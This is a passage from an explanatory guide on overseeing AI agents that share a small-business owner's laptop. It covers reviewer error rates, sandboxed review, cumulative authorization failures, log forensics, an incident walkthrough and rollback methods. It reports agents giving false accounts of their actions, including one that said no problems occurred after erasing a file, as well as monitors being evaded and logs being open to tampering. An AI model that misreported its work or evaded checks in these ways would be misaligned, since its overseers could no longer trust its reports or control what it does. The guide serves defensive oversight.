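Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's 83%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. They also tested an April version of auto mode, which Anthropic has since changed. But part of the problem was that auto mode, by design, doesn't review file edits inside a project, and these made up 51 of the 115 unsafe actions. Even among the actions it did review, it allowed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. More specific requests didn't clearly improve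 the results.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A reviewer that reads only the command may not have enough information to judge it. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file it uses. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a reviewer that examines the command's effects instead. Caper saves a snapshot, runs the command with the network switched off, and gives a model a short report of the files changed and connections attempted. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

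Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a seemingly harmless tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Damage occurred in 62.7% of tasks with auto mode's own review and in 6.9% when Caper replaced it. Caper blocked only 2.0% of matching harmless tasks. The researchers ran auto mode with other companies' models, so the 62.7% doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold. Caper covers only shell commands, and a program that detects the trial run could avoid doing damage until the trial ends.

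### Two approvals and an outcome nobody approved

Suppose the desktop client asks to save a customer list in the Prices folder, so that the coding assistant can test a new order page with it. The owner agrees because the list stays on her laptop. The coding assistant then copies the list into the website's folder. An hour later, it says the page is ready and asks to publish the website. She agrees to that too, which puts her customers' addresses on the internet.

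Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) call this a cumulative authorization failure in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which studies it with a single agent. The failure is harder to detect with two products, because each host has a record of only part of the workflow.

Their remedy is a program that tracks which files each new file came from. If an agent makes a file *z*′ after reading *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, and *L* stands for a file's ancestry, the program keeps

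*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

The website's ancestry would then include the customer list, even if the assistant had renamed the list. The rule is cautious because it counts every file the agent read, even if none of that file's text ended up in the new file. If part of the history is missing, the program reports the result as unknown rather than safe.

Hossain and colleagues then tested how much reviewers needed to see. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, judged requests from a simulated agent.

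| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance, and stating the combined effect didn't help in cases that depended on a chain of several steps. At 33 seconds each, ten of these prompts a day take five and a half minutes and a hundred take nearly an hour, so they suit only the four kinds of action listed earlier.

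Spending can add up in the same way. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a payment split into small pieces always got through when the limit applied only to each piece, and never did when the total was also limited. A total kept by one agent would still leave out what the others spend. The owner can solve this by giving the agents a shared payment card with a monthly limit, which covers all their purchases together. Before she agrees to publish anything, she can read the list of new and changed files.

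### What a useful record holds

After something goes wrong, the owner has to trace a changed file to the agent that changed it, and then to the request that led to the change. This table shows what a log entry must include, using a change to the price list as the example.

| Field | Example | What she can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Desktop client | Which product to stop |
| Session | The one opened at 9:30 | Which of several conversations led to the change |
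| Originating request | "Raise the mug price to 14 euros" | Whether she asked for it |
| Tool call | Write file, with the exact text | What the agent did, as opposed to what it reported |
| Object | The price list in Prices | Which copy changed |
| Versions before and after | 11 and 12 | What the change was, and whether another agent's work disappeared |
| Approval | None needed under the folder's rule | Who or what let the action through |

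A hash of each version is enough to prove that a file changed, but restoring the file requires a saved copy. The approval entry should include the exact action and show whether the decision came from a person or from a standing rule or automatic reviewer.

Some products already record much of this. Claude Code, for instance, can export its permission decisions and tool activity through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data. Each event includes an identifier for the prompt that led to it, so the owner can collect all the exported events that followed from one request. The export covers only Claude Code, so she would still have to match its timestamps with the other agents' records.

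### Why the system log and the agent's account fall short

Windows can log deletions in a folder if the owner has already turned on file auditing for that folder. Each entry includes the user account and the program, but agents that share her account all appear under her name, and the program may be PowerShell, which she also uses. If Windows also logs each program launch, she can trace PowerShell back to the program that started it. That may identify the agent, but it won't identify the session or request that led to the deletion.

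Separate accounts make the agent easier to identify. Any file the browser assistant creates from its own Windows account has that account's name attached. Microsoft lists this among its aims for agent accounts, along with a log that reveals tampering, but in December 2025 it described the log as a principle rather than a finished feature.

Asking the agents is the quickest way to find out what happened, but also the least reliable. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the agent's reaction to the harm was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. Right after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred. People are more likely to publish striking failures, so these shares may not hold for ordinary mistakes.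 In any case, an agent answers from its context, which contains nothing about what the other agents did. Its answer can suggest where to look, but an apology doesn't prove that the agent caused the harm.

### What Claude Cowork's logs revealed

In March 2026, Pluto Security examined the logs, code and virtual machine of Claude Cowork on macOS. As a security company, it benefits if people worry about agents, but most of its findings describe files that others could inspect.

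| Question | Could the logs answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which tools did the agent call, when, and with what result? | Yes, in a transcript for each session |
| What did the user ask for? | Yes, in plain text |
| Which agent started a sub-agent? | Yes, from the session identifiers |
| Did Cowork receive approval to open a folder? | Yes, with the folder and the decision |
| Did a request come from the phone or the computer? | No |

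Deleting a session removed its screenshots but left the sub-agents' transcripts and the main log. Keeping these files helps an investigator, but it may surprise someone who deleted a session to remove private data. Any program on the computer could read them.

The transcript is less reliable than Pluto suggests by calling it the definitive record. The file permissions Pluto found also let programs running under the user's account change the logs, including an agent with an unrestricted command line. A logged approval doesn't prove that a person gave it either, since a browser extension could approve Dispatch requests by itself in the test described earlier. The transcripts also include the model's reasoning, which is again self-reported by the agent.

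Cowork has changed a good deal since then. New tasks on individual plans no longer run on the computer, though those started there before 6 October still do. According to Anthropic's documentation in March, Cowork was excluded from its audit logs and its Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records. Anthropic now says that the API captures Cowork on web and mobile, and that owners of Team and Enterprise plans can export Cowork events to their own monitoring tools. Pluto's findings therefore apply mainly to older local tasks. If the shop owner uses Cowork, she can find out in advance what record remains by giving it a harmless task.

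### A report vanishes at 14:20

At 14:20, the owner can't find the September sales report she finished at 13:30. Her laptop takes a snapshot every hour, and she has switched on file auditing for her work folders.

1. *Stop the agents.* She ends all three sessions and pauses scheduled tasks, including any in the cloud. She doesn't ask an agent to find the file, because it might create a new one with the same name or change something else while searching.
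2. *Preserve the logs.* She copies the agents' session records, the Windows logs and the website's Git history to an external drive, then unplugs it. She deletes no sessions and leaves the Recycle Bin alone.
3. *Order the events.* Some logs use universal time, so she converts everything to the laptop's clock before comparing entries. The result is the timeline below.
4. *Find the last writer.* She first searches for the file elsewhere, in case an agent only moved it. The Windows log then shows that PowerShell deleted it at 14:09, and that the coding assistant had started PowerShell a second earlier. The browser assistant's account has no access to that folder.
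5. *Find the request.* The coding assistant was rebuilding the website, as she had asked. Nothing in that request concerned the report, so she also has to find out why it was in the website's folder.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | She asks the desktop client to put the report where the website can use it | Client's session record |
| 13:52 | She approves a move to the website's build folder | Client's session record |
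| 14:00 | The snapshot includes the report in that folder | Snapshot |
| 14:08 | She asks the coding assistant to rebuild the website from scratch | Assistant's session record |
| 14:09 | She approves `npm run clean`, which empties the build folder | Assistant's session record and Windows log |
| 14:11 | The assistant writes new pages there | Assistant's session record and Windows log |

The desktop client shouldn't have had access to the website's folder. The owner had connected the folder that morning for another job and forgotten to disconnect it. She had approved both the move and the clean-up, but the first prompt didn't show that the build folder was temporary, and the second didn't list the files the clean-up would delete.

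6. *Restore the file.* She copies the report out of the 14:00 snapshot into Invoices and opens it to make sure it is complete. Restoring the whole folder would have erased the pages written at 14:11.
7. *Remove the path.* She disconnects the client from the website's folder and keeps originals out of the build folder. She also changes the clean-up script so that it lists the files and stops if it finds one that the build didn't create. Then she puts a dummy report in the folder and runs the script to check that it stops.

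If she had blamed the coding assistant and stopped at the fourth step, the client could have moved another original into the build folder the next day. If both agents had run PowerShell at 14:09 and Windows had not logged what started each copy, she would have had to record the last writer as "unknown" and close both routes.

### Snapshots, version history and inverse actions

The owner had three possible ways to reverse a change, and each suits different damage.

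| Method | What it restores | Best for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | A folder or disk as it was at one moment | Damage to many files at once | Anything created since, including good work if she restores everything |
| Version history | Earlier versions of a single file | One bad edit among good ones | Files or changes that nobody had saved to the history |
| Inverse action | The effect of one change | Database records and settings | Actions for which nobody prepared an inverse |

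With hourly snapshots, she can lose up to an hour of work, or half an hour on average. Git would not have saved the report, because projects usually exclude their build folders from it. An inverse action could have restored the files only if the clean-up tool had saved them before deleting them, as CoAgent's registered tools do. An agent that wipes the laptop's disk would also destroy any snapshots stored there, so she needs one backup that no agent can reach.

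Many people have no such copy. Of the reports with a known outcome that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% involved a loss that nobody could reverse, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix.

The same researchers built YoloFS, which holds an agent's file changes in a staging area until the user accepts them and saves a snapshot after each command so that the agent can go back. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. The changes in the other three remained staged, so a user could still have rejected them. YoloFS runs on Linux, so the shop owner can't use it on her Windows laptop, but she gets a similar effect by letting the coding assistant change only a working copy.

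Relying on the agent to undo damage works less well. When Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS on their 102 tasks, the agent rolled back changes in 66. Damage remained in 33 of the other 36. The test measured only the state in which the agent left the files, so a careful user might have caught more of the damage before accepting the changes.

### What can't be undone

None of these methods can recall a sent message or make an exposed password secret again. Restoring the owner's mailbox to an earlier state does not remove a sent email from the recipient's mailbox. The owner may be able to cancel an order or get a refund, but that depends on the seller.

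As soon as she suspects that an agent has sent a password off the laptop, she should change it from another device, log out all other sessions of that account and withdraw any access keys, even if she doesn't yet know everything that happened. She can then check the account's history for logins she doesn't recognise. Restoring the laptop from a snapshot first would delay these steps, and if the snapshot included the browser's saved logins, it could put the old password back.
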